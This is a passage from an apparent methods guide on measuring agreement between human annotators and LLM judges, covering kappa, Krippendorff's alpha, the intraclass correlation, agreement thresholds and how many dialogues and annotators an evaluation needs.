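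Kappa can also be higher when one annotator is stricter than the other. If all ten disagreements in the first set were dialogues that Ana passed and Ben failed, kappa would rise slightly, from 0.44 to 0.46. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, object that systematic disagreement raises kappa in this way. Artstein and Poesio reply that there is more reason to trust a verdict when a lenient annotator and a strict one agree on it. But for judging whether new annotators could reproduce the scores, they recommend pi or Krippendorff's alpha, which pool everyone's scores before calculating chance agreement. They add that the difference from kappa is usually small.

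### Weighted kappa for rating scales

On a 5-point scale, ordinary kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as just as bad as a 1 against a 5. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, allowed some disagreements to count more than others. The most common version squares the difference between the two scores:

κ_w = 1 − Σ(i − j)²O_ij / Σ(i − j)²E_ij

O_ij is the number of items that the first annotator scored i and the second scored j. E_ij is the number expected by chance, given how often each annotator used each score.

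The weights can change the result substantially. *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) describes two neurologists who sorted 149 patients in Winnipeg into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They agreed on the class for 43% of patients. Ordinary kappa, calculated from the paper's table, is 0.21. Quadratic weighted kappa is higher, at 0.52, because 64 of the 85 disagreements were between neighboring classes.

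Weighted kappa suits two annotators who use ordered levels. When it squares the distance between ratings, small disagreements count for very little, since a single 1 against 5 counts as much as sixteen cases of 4 against 5. Weighted kappa may therefore be high even if annotators can't tell a 4 from a 5 on the clarification criterion. Reporting the share of exact matches alongside it would reveal the problem.

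### Krippendorff's alpha and missing ratings

Both kinds of kappa are designed for two annotators who score every item. Annotation projects are rarely that tidy. In the travel-agent study, for instance, most annotators scored only a small share of the dialogues. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of annotators and doesn't need a score from everyone. Its general form is

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the disagreement between scores for the same item and D_e is the disagreement between scores picked at random from the whole collection. Here is a small example with three annotators:

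| | Dialogue 1 | Dialogue 2 | Dialogue 3 | Dialogue 4 | Dialogue 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 2 | – | 4 |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | – | 1 | – |
| Cleo | – | 4 | 3 | 1 | – |
| Average squared difference | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 | – |

Dialogue 5 drops out because only Ana scored it, which leaves nine scores.

1. For each remaining dialogue, take every pair of scores, square the difference, and average the results. For dialogue 2, the squared differences are 1, 0 and 1, and their average is 0.67.
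2. Average these figures over the dialogues, counting each dialogue once for every score it received. This gives D_o = (2 × 0 + 3 × 0.67 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 9 = 0.44.
3. Do the same for all 36 possible pairs among the nine scores, whichever dialogue they came from. This gives D_e = 5.5.
4. Alpha is 1 − 0.44 / 5.5, or 0.92.

This calculation treats the scores as numbers. If it treated them as unordered labels, so that every mismatch counted the same, alpha would be only 0.48. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) works through a larger example, with four observers, 12 items and 7 of the 48 ratings missing. Alpha is 0.74 if the scores are treated as unordered labels, 0.82 as ranks and 0.85 as numbers. An alpha is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states which version it used.

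Alpha has the same problem with lopsided scores as kappa. It is 0.45 for Ana and Ben's mostly good dialogues. Alpha is also unstable in small samples. If Cleo had given dialogue 3 a 5 instead of a 3, it would have fallen from 0.92 to 0.63.

### The intraclass correlation and the strict annotator

The intraclass correlation (ICC) splits the variation in numerical scores into parts:

ICC = V_dialogues / (V_dialogues + V_annotators + V_noise)

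V_dialogues is the variance from real differences between dialogues, V_annotators is the variance from some annotators being stricter overall than others, and V_noise is the remaining variance. This version of the formula measures absolute agreement, meaning whether annotators give the same scores. Without V_annotators, it measures consistency, meaning whether they put the dialogues in the same order with the same gaps between scores.

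The two can differ a lot. Suppose Ben always scores one point lower than Ana:

| | Dialogue 1 | Dialogue 2 | Dialogue 3 | Dialogue 4 | Dialogue 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Ben | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Exact matches | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa, unweighted | −0.25 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, scores as numbers | 0.65 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.68 |
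| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.72 |
| ICC, consistency | 1.00 |
| Ordinary (Pearson) correlation | 1.00 |

The correlation is perfect even though Ana and Ben never give the same score. The difference is harmless if both score every dialogue, because Ben's strictness lowers all the agents' scores equally. But if Ana scores the old booking agent and Ben scores the new one, his strictness will make the new agent look a point worse. Absolute agreement also matters when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 4, Ana would pass three of these dialogues and Ben only one.

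An ICC can describe one annotator's scores or the average of several. Averaging over k annotators divides V_annotators and V_noise by k. If one annotator's scores have a reliability of 0.40, the average of five such annotators has a reliability of 0.77. A paper that reports only the second figure can make annotators seem much more alike than they are. The ICC of 0.85 in the grading-scale study by Li and colleagues was based on averages, so it doesn't show how closely any one student matched any one model.

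Hayes and Krippendorff raise a similar objection to Cronbach's alpha, which is a different statistic from Krippendorff's alpha. Cronbach's alpha is suitable for assessing the reliability of an average, but it measures consistency, so it would be a perfect 1.00 for Ana and Ben.

The ICC works well when annotators give numerical scores and a developer wants to know where the variation comes from. But it assumes that the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 4 to 5, and its simplest formulas need a score from every annotator on every dialogue. It also has several versions, and "ICC = 0.7" alone doesn't show which one was used.

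### What low agreement can mean

Low agreement has at least four possible causes, and they call for different remedies.

A low ICC may mean that the dialogues are too alike. Suppose the noise in annotators' scores has a variance of 0.5 and everyone is equally strict. If the dialogues range from terrible to excellent and their quality has a variance of 1.5, the ICC is 1.5 / 2.0, or 0.75. If they all come from one good agent and the variance is 0.2, the ICC is 0.2 / 0.7, or 0.29, although the annotators are just as careful. This might partly explain the near-zero agreement on fluency that Bonzi and colleagues found in their practice consultations. When the dialogues are too alike, scores bunch in a narrow range and most disagreements are a single point. Adding some clearly bad dialogues and recalculating the ICC will confirm that similarity is the cause.

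An unclear rubric usually produces disagreements with a pattern. The Winnipeg neurologist rated 33 patients as "certain" whom the New Orleans neurologist rated as only "probable", while the reverse happened five times. They evidently drew the line between the two categories in different places. Tabulating each annotator's scores will reveal such a pattern, and reading the dialogues where the scores differ most will often show which words in the rubric are responsible. *Systematic and Random Disagreement and the Reliability of Nominal Data* (2008) proposes separate measures of systematic and random disagreement, partly to help researchers improve their instructions.

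Careless annotators disagree with everyone else without much pattern, and they also agree poorly with their own earlier scores when the same dialogue comes up again. It is therefore worth slipping a few repeated dialogues into each annotator's batch and recording how long each dialogue takes. Any score submitted after ten seconds on a 20-turn dialogue is suspicious.

Finally, annotators may have different opinions. One thinks it was considerate to ask the Lisbon traveler about a wheelchair, and another thinks it was presumptuous. Both can explain their scores and would give the same ones next week, and a clearer definition of proactiveness may not bring them together. Repeated dialogues also help here, because carelessness is an unlikely explanation if Ana and Ben each agree with their own earlier scores but not with each other. Asking them is the easiest way to find out whether they understand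 the rubric differently or understand it the same way but value different things.

### Calibration, rationales and adjudication

Projects use three common methods to deal with disagreement, and each can distort the agreement figure if developers use it at the wrong time.

In a calibration session, annotators score a few dialogues separately, then discuss where they differed and why. This is a good way to find gaps in a rubric, but scores that people have discussed are no longer independent, so they can't show how well the rubric works for someone who missed the discussion. Artstein and Poesio summarize Krippendorff's advice to use three or more annotators who work independently from written instructions fixed in advance. Agreement should therefore be measured on new dialogues, scored after the discussion has ended and the rubric is final.

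Anything the group decides also has to go into the rubric. Artstein and Poesio warn that long-term collaborators may agree because they know what the study is looking for, not because the instructions are clear. If Ana and Ben decide between themselves that a $640 offer counts as clarification, their agreement will improve, but the rubric given to the LLM judge won't include that rule.

Written rationales, which are short explanations of each score, make it much easier to tell an unclear rubric from a difference of opinion. If one annotator writes "The agent never asked about the budget" and another writes "the offer was a clever way to find out the budget", they are reading the rule differently. An annotator who writes "I'd be offended by that question" is expressing a personal taste. Rationales take time to write, and a person can write a reasonable explanation for a score they gave on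 impulse.

In adjudication, a third person or a discussion settles each disagreement to produce a single consensus score. This score is often a better reference for checking an LLM judge, but adjudication can't make the original scores more reliable. Developers should therefore calculate agreement before adjudication and keep every annotator's original scores.

### Where the thresholds come from

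Many papers describe a kappa above 0.6 as "substantial" agreement. The label comes from Landis and Koch (1977), who called their divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing an example involving two neurologists. Other authors have drawn the lines elsewhere. The handbook chapter *Benchmarking Inter-Rater Reliability Coefficients* compares the Landis and Koch scale with later ones by Fleiss (1981) and Altman (1991). In computational linguistics, a stricter convention spread from Krippendorff's 1980 work on content analysis.

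| Scale | Main divisions | A coefficient of 0.65 is |
|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | 0.41–0.60 moderate, 0.61–0.80 substantial, above 0.80 almost perfect | Substantial |
| Fleiss | Below 0.40 poor, 0.40–0.75 intermediate to good, above 0.75 excellent | Intermediate to good |
| Altman | 0.41–0.60 moderate, 0.61–0.80 good, above 0.80 very good | Good |
| Krippendorff | 0.67–0.80 allows tentative conclusions, above 0.80 good | Too low even for tentative conclusions |

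Krippendorff later wrote that even 0.800 is "a pretty low standard". *ProactBench*'s alpha of 0.69 would be substantial on the first scale and barely usable on the last. Some papers report a range of levels instead of a single one. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes "moderate-to-strong agreement" among people who checked its simulated users' profiles.

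A single threshold can't work for every task, because the coefficient depends on more than how well people agree. Ana and Ben disagreed ten times on each set of dialogues, but their agreement counted as moderate on one set and substantial on the other. The neurologists' agreement goes from "fair" to "moderate" on Landis and Koch's own scale when the weights change, even though the diagnoses stay the same.

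The size of the study matters too. According to the benchmarking chapter, a coefficient of 0.50 from two raters, two categories and ten subjects isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. Hayes and Krippendorff more usefully estimate the risk that the true value is below the required minimum. In their example, five observers rated the tone of 40 newspaper articles and reached an alpha of 0.76. The true alpha had about a 1% chance of being below 0.70 but a 95% chance of being below 0.80.

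The minimum acceptable reliability depends on what the scores are for. A reliability of 0.5 is far too low if a developer is deciding whether to refund one traveler because an annotator gave the dialogue a failing grade. It may be adequate for comparing two agents over several hundred dialogues, because random errors largely cancel out in the averages.

Systematic errors don't cancel out, and the usual coefficients don't separate them from random ones. Reidsma and Carletta (2008) showed with simulated data that a model could learn well from quite unreliable labels if the disagreements were random, but had trouble with much more reliable labels if the disagreements followed a pattern that it could learn. For training or tuning a judge, human scores with an alpha of 0.8 and one consistently odd annotator could therefore be worse than scores with an alpha of 0.6 and only random errors.

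### When disagreement is worth keeping

Some researchers treat disagreement between annotators as part of the result, not as something to reduce, and they object to rubrics and procedures that push annotators toward one answer. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) distinguish two aims in *ALTRA-TEST*. Most projects need one target score per item, so only the judgment that annotators share is useful to them. Other projects study the range of people's views, so forcing annotators to agree would remove the variation they want to measure.

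A grading project for a booking agent can have both aims. Suppose ten annotators score the wheelchair question for proactiveness. Seven give it a 5 and three, who find it presumptuous, give it a 1, so the average is 3.8. On another dialogue, eight annotators give a 4 and two give a 3, which also averages 3.8. Nearly everyone thought the agent in the second dialogue was fairly good, but opinion on the first was split, and the developer might well want to change the question to "Would any help at the airport be useful?" The average doesn't show this split, and a majority vote shows even less of it because it records only a 5.

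The annotators' backgrounds may also matter. If the three low scores all came from people who use wheelchairs or travel with someone who does, their opinion arguably deserves more weight than a 7-to-3 vote gives it. Omar and colleagues note that a model can agree with a typical annotator in a pool but disagree with a smaller group, and they suggest testing each group separately when that matters.

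This argument has limits. Whether the Lisbon agent booked the flight is a matter of fact, and an annotator who missed the error in the tool log is wrong. Even on matters of taste, a single unusual score could come from a distinct point of view or from inattention, and we can't tell which without a repeated dialogue or a rationale. Omar and colleagues, who mostly study shared judgments, treat agreement of around 0.2 as the minimum sign that annotators share any judgment a model could reproduce.

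Keeping every annotator's individual scores takes almost no extra effort. A developer can still average them for training or for checking a judge, and can look at the individual scores when annotators split into two groups over a dialogue.

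## How many dialogues and how many annotators are needed?

Scoring one dialogue ten times costs about as much as scoring ten dialogues once each, and the better choice depends on what the scores are for.

| Purpose | What limits accuracy | Reasonable starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring one dialogue | Noise in each annotator's score | Three to six annotators |
| Choosing criteria | Noise, and the number and variety of dialogues | 200 or more varied dialogues, with three annotators each |
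| Ranking agents | The number of dialogues and the total number of annotators | A few hundred dialogues per agent, with one annotator each but dozens of annotators overall |
| Checking a judge | The number of dialogues, especially bad ones | 100 dialogues for a rough check, several hundred for a precise one |

These figures are rough, and criteria that annotators find hard to score need more of everything.

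### Scoring one dialogue

Averaging several annotators' scores removes part of the noise. The Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, gives the reliability of the average:

rel_k = k × rel₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × rel₁)

Here rel₁ is the reliability of one annotator's scores and k is the number of annotators. Suppose rel₁ is 0.40, so that real differences between dialogues account for 0.40 of the variance and noise for the other 0.60. Averaging three annotators' scores leaves the real differences unchanged but divides the noise variance by three, to 0.20. The reliability of the average is then 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.20), or 0.67.

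| Reliability of one annotator | Average of 3 | Average of 5 | Average of 10 | Annotators needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 16 |
| 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 6 |
| 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 3 |

The first few annotators help most. With a starting reliability of 0.40, six annotators reach 0.80, but getting to 0.90 takes 14.

Extra annotators barely improve reliability when people already agree closely. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored language models' responses, and the average correlation between pairs of annotators was 0.967. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts that averaging two people's scores would give a reliability of 0.98, and that averaging all nine would give 0.996, the figure the paper reports.

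The formula assumes that annotators make independent errors. If the Lisbon agent's friendly tone leads all six annotators to score it too high, averaging their scores will not remove the inflation. The formula also treats differences of opinion as noise, but recruiting more annotators would not settle the disagreement over the wheelchair question.

The number of annotators also affects how good a judge looks. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), three people scored each of 198 outputs, and the judge agreed with their average more closely than the people agreed with one another. The researchers attribute this mostly to averaging, which reduces the noise in individual scores. Suppose a judge's scores correlate at 0.70 with the true quality of the dialogues, and one annotator's reliability is 0.40. The judge will then correlate at about 0.44 with one annotator, 0.57 with the average of three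 and 0.65 with the average of ten. Correlations from two studies are therefore hard to compare if one used more annotators per item.

### Choosing criteria

To decide whether two criteria overlap, a developer needs a fairly precise correlation between them. The usual way to calculate its margin of error is to convert the correlation r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for n dialogues. With 200 dialogues, as in the travel-agent study, and an observed correlation of 0.60, z is 0.693 and its standard error is 0.071. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.50 to 0.68. With 50 dialogues it would be 0.39 to 0.75, and with 800 it would be 0.55 to 0.64.

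Correcting the correlation between two criteria for noise also widens its interval. If three annotators score each dialogue and their average has a reliability of 0.67, an interval of 0.50 to 0.68 becomes 0.75 to just over 1, around a corrected correlation of 0.90. The new interval includes the usual limit of 0.85, so the two criteria could be clearly distinct or identical.

Tripling the number of ratings from 600 to 1,800 would narrow the interval to about 0.82–0.97 if the extra ratings went to 400 new dialogues, or to about 0.83–0.96 if they came from six more annotators on each of the original 200. These calculations treat the reliability as known, so the real intervals would be somewhat wider. The two options are about equally precise, but new dialogues are usually the better choice because they can come from different agents and less cooperative travelers.

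### Ranking agents on a fixed budget

For ranking agents, precise scores for single dialogues matter much less. What counts is the error in each agent's average score, and its variance is

V_dialogues / N + V_noise / (N × K)

where N is the number of dialogues and K is the number of annotators per dialogue. A fixed budget fixes N × K, so the noise term stays the same however the developer divides the ratings. The other term grows as N shrinks, so it is best to have one annotator per dialogue. For 600 ratings, again with variances of 0.40 and 0.60, the errors are:

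| Dialogues | Annotators per dialogue | Standard error of the agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 0.041 |
| 300 | 2 | 0.048 |
| 200 | 3 | 0.055 |
| 60 | 10 | 0.088 |

Two studies with real annotators support this. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Steen and Markert (2021) had 60 crowd workers judge the coherence and repetitiveness of summaries of 100 news articles. Each article had five summaries, four from summarizing systems and one from a human writer, and three workers judged each summary. They then drew smaller samples from these 1,500 judgments per quality. For the same number of judgments, samples with one judgment per summary recovered the full study's system scores at least as well as samples with several, and usually better.

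The crowd workers often disagreed about individual summaries, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.22 for coherence on a 7-point scale. But when Steen and Markert split the study into halves with no workers or articles in common, the system scores from the two halves correlated at 0.96. Scores on a criterion with poor agreement can therefore still rank systems well, provided the disagreements are mostly random.

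*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) reached the same conclusion about translations. Professional translators marked errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems, with three translators for every document. The researchers used these data to simulate many smaller studies, and checked how often all the significant differences between systems in one study had the same direction in a repeat study. Rating a set of documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. The researchers caution that their raters were experts, and that noisier raters might change the result.

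The number of dialogues needed depends on how similar the agents are. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and one annotator scores each dialogue. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 0.25 points, a developer needs about 250 dialogues per agent. Detecting a difference of 0.5 points takes about 63 per agent, and detecting a difference of 0.1 points takes nearly 1,600.

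### Why some studies recommend ten or more raters

The Decoder reported in April 2026 that the usual three to five raters per item are too few and that reliable benchmarks need at least ten (*AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*). The report was based on *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology.

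It followed a simulation by some of the same researchers, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024). They generated ratings that resembled real human ones, for example of how toxic a comment is, and simulated two models that predict such ratings. Model A's answers followed the same pattern as the simulated human ratings, while model B's were slightly distorted. The researchers wanted to find out how many items and raters a significance test needed to detect that A was better.

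The number of items and raters needed depended on the metric. Mean absolute error measures the distance between a model's average answer and the average human rating on each item. With it, 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters each, or 25,000 ratings in total, and extra raters helped more than extra items. When the researchers instead counted the items on which one model came closer to the human average than the other, extra items helped more.

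*Forest vs Tree* extended this to categorical ratings, such as toxic or not toxic. Pandita and colleagues tried budgets of 100 to 50,000 ratings and 1 to 500 raters per item. The table shows the smallest budget that detected the difference between the models, and the best number of raters per item for that budget. Accuracy compares the model's most common answer with the majority vote, while total variation compares the full spread of answers.

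| Data | Accuracy: budget | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: budget | Total variation: raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive comments, 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, point of view | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, job changes | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), written by two of the researchers, summarizes the result more carefully than the news story's headline figure does. It says that reliable results "often" need more than ten raters and that about 1,000 ratings can be enough. It recommends more items rather than more raters for measuring agreement with the majority vote. In the table, one or two raters per item were best for accuracy on four of the five datasets.

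The largest numbers of raters are impractical because they leave too few items in the test. A budget of 1,000 ratings with 120 raters per item would cover only eight comments, and 250 ratings with 240 raters would cover a single tweet. So few items are enough in the simulation because model B's answers are distorted to the same degree on every item. A real booking agent may handle simple trips well but fail whenever a traveler needs a wheelchair, and a test of eight dialogues could easily miss that.

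The best number of raters also depends on the statistic. For total variation, 40 to 240 raters gave the lowest p-values, but at the same budgets, Pandita and colleagues found the narrowest confidence intervals with one to eight raters.

Both simulations treated every rating as if it came from a different person. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (May 2026), Pandita, Welty and colleagues dropped that assumption. They resampled real ratings and kept track of who gave each one, so a harsh rater stayed harsh across items.

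This made the differences between models harder to detect. For mean absolute error, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on the chatbot safety data and from 9 to 20 on the toxic comments. The total number of ratings needed for the toxic comments grew two- to fivefold, depending on the metric. For accuracy on those comments, one rater per item was still best, but the total rose from 500 ratings to 2,500.

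Comparing models also takes many more ratings when the models are more alike. When the researchers reduced the distortion in model B's answers from 30% to 20%, the number of ratings needed for accuracy on the chatbot data rose from 5,000 and exceeded 50,000, the largest number they tried.

### Why the results are compatible

The studies of summaries and translations compare systems' average scores, in which random errors largely cancel out.

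The simulations measure how closely each of two models matches human ratings on each item. Noise in the human ratings doesn't cancel out in mean absolute error, because the error is positive whether the human average is too high or too low. The noise adds to both models' errors and hides the difference between them. The best remedy is a more precise human average for each item, which requires more raters per item. Measuring the full spread of opinion also takes many raters, since one person's rating can't show how much people disagree.

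A developer ranking two booking agents faces the same problem as Steen and Markert and should collect many dialogues with one rating each. The simulations are closer to the task of choosing between two LLM judges that are meant to reproduce annotators' scores. For that task, several annotators per dialogue are worth paying for if the comparison uses each judge's distance from the annotators' average score, but much less so if it only counts how often each judge matches a pass/fail verdict.

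### Few annotators or many?

A study should use many annotators, even if only one scores each dialogue. Suppose some people prefer chatty agents and others prefer terse ones, so that the score difference between two agents varies across annotators with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. With three annotators, this variation alone gives the average difference a standard error of 0.29 points, however many dialogues they score. With 60 annotators, the standard error falls to 0.06.

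Steen and Markert simulated the consequences with systems that were equally good overall. They used 100 articles and three judgments per summary, and varied the number of annotators. When the same three annotators judged every summary, an ordinary t-test found a significant difference in about 40% of trials, rather than the expected 5%. With 60 annotators, the rate was still about three percentage points too high.

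The t-test is unreliable here because it treats each score as independent, although one annotator's scores all reflect that person's preferences. A mixed-effects model corrects this by estimating how each annotator and each document shifts the scores. A simpler solution is to give separate groups of annotators separate blocks of dialogues, average the scores within each block, and test the block averages.

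Readers can't check for this problem if a paper omits the number of annotators. Of the 95 evaluations of summaries that Steen and Markert surveyed, 58 did not give the total number of annotators, and another 25 used five or fewer.

How dialogues are assigned to annotators also matters. Riley and colleagues found that rankings became much more stable when the same translator rated every system's version of a document. For English–German, they were about twice as stable as without this rule. When comparing two booking agents, this means giving both agents the same traveler's request and having the same annotator grade both dialogues, so that the annotator's strictness affects both agents equally.

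Riley and colleagues also recommend giving each annotator an equal share of the work, but their evidence is mixed. Equal shares made rankings more stable for English–German but less stable for English–Chinese. They attribute the English–Chinese result to unusually noisy ratings of individual documents. Equal shares still seem sensible for a developer who doesn't know whether the fastest annotator is typical.

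Rescaling each annotator's scores to the same average and spread can partly correct for an uneven division of work. But if one annotator scored only the worst agent, rescaling would also remove the real difference between that agent and the others.

Some dialogues still need two annotators so that the developer can measure agreement. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people worked in three pairs, and both members of each pair labeled the same 30 responses, for a total of 180 labels on 90 responses. With fixed pairs, if one pair gives lower scores, the developer can't tell whether its members are stricter or the responses they labeled are worse. Riley and colleagues rotated their seven English–German translators so that neighboring batches shared two of their three raters. This overlap links all the raters' scores, which makes a strict rater easier to identify.

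### How many dialogues does it take to check a judge?

About 100 dialogues are often enough for a first check of a judge, but the resulting agreement figure will be imprecise. Published confidence intervals show how much sample size matters. Harfi and colleagues checked their judge against majority verdicts on 45 items. *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), which tests whether models ask for clarification of scientific problems, used 80 cases. *MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a test of voice assistants in group conversations, used 458 pass/fail checks.

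| Study | Items | Kappa between judge and people | 95% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harfi and colleagues | 45 | 0.59 (weighted) | 0.34–0.79 | 0.45 |
| *SCICONVBENCH*, final answer correct | 80 | 0.64 | 0.40–0.83 | 0.43 |
| Xiong and colleagues | 458 | 0.63 | 0.57–0.69 | 0.12 |

The three kappas are nearly the same, but only the last is estimated precisely. An interval's width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes about four times as many items.

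A correlation from a small sample can be statistically significant but imprecise. In *T1-Bench* (2026), people and an LLM judge scored the coherence and helpfulness of 60 agent conversations. Their coherence scores had a correlation of 0.457, with a p-value below 0.001, but by the usual approximation the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.65.

The mix of good and bad dialogues also matters. On the same 80 cases in *SCICONVBENCH*, one judge matched human verdicts on memory consistency 83.8% of the time, but kappa was only 0.20, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.46. This is probably because one verdict was rare. If 5% of a booking agent's dialogues should fail, a random sample of 100 will contain about five failures, and missing one lowers the judge's detection rate by 20 percentage points.

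A developer can include more of the dialogues that the judge failed, then weight the results to match the full collection. The developer should choose randomly within both the failed and the passed dialogues. The sample should exclude any dialogues used to tune the judge's prompt, as *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends.

Even a narrow interval may leave out some of the uncertainty. Harfi and colleagues calculated theirs by repeatedly resampling the items but not the raters, so it reflects how much kappa might change with different dialogues but not with different raters.

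### Crowd workers or experts?

Crowd workers are cheaper than experts, and several of them can sometimes replace one expert. If an expert's scores have a reliability of 0.60 and a crowd worker's 0.40, the average of three crowd workers' scores has a reliability of 0.67. If a crowd worker's reliability is only 0.20, it takes six to match the expert.

But averaging more annotators reduces only random errors. The crowd workers who scored the SummEval news summaries hardly distinguished between its four criteria, and averaging more of them would have reproduced the same halo effect. Crowd workers are therefore riskier for deciding which criteria to merge than for ranking agents, where Steen and Markert got consistent results from them.

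*Rating Roulette* (2025) finds much lower agreement among crowd workers than among experts on SummEval. However, the comparison probably uses the scores the experts gave after their round of corrections, so it doesn't clearly show that experts agree with each other more.

Experts also differ from one another. In the study by Riley and colleagues, professional translators who did the same task regularly could still disagree about whether an error was minor or major.

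The choice of annotators should depend on the criterion. Checking whether the agent explained an airline's refund rule correctly requires someone who knows the rule. Judging whether travelers would welcome a question about a wheelchair requires no knowledge of airlines, and a varied group of travelers may be better at it than the airline's staff.

### The case for one trusted expert

Many companies can't afford dozens of annotators. *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025), a guide for practitioners on hamel.dev, advises most small and medium-sized companies to appoint a single expert as a "benevolent dictator". For a booking agent, this might be the head of customer service. Others can offer opinions, but the expert decides what counts as good, which avoids long arguments over individual dialogues. A company that seems to need five experts to judge one conversation may be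 trying to make its product do too much. The guide adds that companies working across several fields or cultures may need several annotators and should measure how well the annotators agree.

Letting one person decide makes sense for questions of company policy, such as whether a $640 offer counts as clarification. A vote among annotators isn't obviously better, and one person can decide quickly and write the decision into the rubric.

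Relying on a single annotator is riskier when the scores are supposed to represent what users want. In *DelegationBench* (2026), a study of when agents should ask before acting, three annotators chose between acting, asking and two other responses in the same 156 situations. The kappa for each pair of annotators was only 0.41 to 0.48. One annotator wanted the agent to act in 61 situations and another in 76, and an agent built to suit either of them would often have annoyed the other. Confidence ratings didn't help show who was right, since one annotator gave the maximum rating to 155 of the 156 labels.

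How reliable an LLM judge appears can also depend on which expert checks it. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts checked an LLM judge's scores, and the judge's kappa with individual experts ranged from 0.66 to 0.88. A team with only one of those experts might have considered the judge barely adequate or excellent, depending on which expert they had.

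A similar gap appears in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), where three judges agreed with one annotator on 80–90% of claims and with another on 90–95%. The two annotators labeled different claims, so the gap could come from the annotators or from the claims. Both had labeled the same 49 claims at the start, with 87.8% agreement, but a larger shared set would have made the cause easier to find.

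With a single annotator, the developer also has no agreement between humans to compare the judge's agreement to, as in *AdaPlanBench*. *NC-Bench* (2026), a test of conversational skills, checked its judges against one person on 60 responses. The pass/fail kappa was about 0.90, high enough that the missing comparison matters little.

A second annotator can label just part of the sample to limit the work. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), one expert labeled 320 responses, and a second labeled 100 of them without seeing the first expert's labels or the judge's. On one of the distinctions, the judge's kappa with the first expert was 0.52, and the two experts' kappa with each other was only 0.54, so the distinction itself was probably hard to make. Without the second expert's labels, the judge's score would have looked disappointing.

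## How closely do LLM judges reproduce human scores?

How well an LLM judge agrees with people varies by task, from about as well as people agree with one another to barely at all. Eight studies from 2026 measured this agreement on agents performing tasks or on multi-turn conversations.

*Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) had coding agents fix real software problems by talking to a simulated user who could not run code. It paired four models with three kinds of agent software, and people scored 30 dialogues from each of the 12 combinations. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared two judges with three annotators on conversations with retail and telecom voice agents. *ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scored agents on simulated office, retail, travel and other tasks. A turn in that study is one step of the agent's work (a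 thought, an action and its result), so it need not involve a user. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) used conversations written by paid scriptwriters, had language models write alternative replies, and had five annotators rate each reply.

The other four are *T1-Bench*, whose agents handle bookings and other customer service; Deng and colleagues' study of chatbots facing emotionally and ethically difficult users; Xiong and colleagues' voice benchmark; and *ProactBench*.

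| Study | What people and the judge scored | Items | Annotators per item | Agreement among people | Agreement between judge and people | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and Flanigan | Naturalness and coherence, 1–3 | 360 dialogues | – | – | Weighted kappa 0.70 and 0.51 | Gemma 4 31B |
| Singh and colleagues | Ten measures, including safety and efficiency | 242 conversations | 3 | Correlations of 0.90 and 0.98 between averages | Correlations of 0.30 to 0.94 between averages | GPT-4.1, GPT-5 |
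| *T1-Bench* | Helpfulness and coherence, 1–5 | 60 conversations | 6 | Alpha 0.66 and 0.69 | Rank correlation 0.53 and 0.46 | Gemma 4 26B |
| Deng and colleagues | Tone, ethical guidance, empathy and engagement, 1–10 | 70 dialogues | 3 | ICC 0.68–0.72 for the average of three | Rank correlation 0.34–0.65 | GPT-4o |
| Wu and colleagues | Four criteria for the agent's working process, 0–1 | 50 turns | 3 | Kappa 0.87 | Correlation 0.91, kappa 0.85 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
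| Xiong and colleagues | Pass/fail checks on voice replies | 458 checks | At least 2 for 340 checks, 1 for the rest | Kappa 0.56 | Kappa 0.63 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
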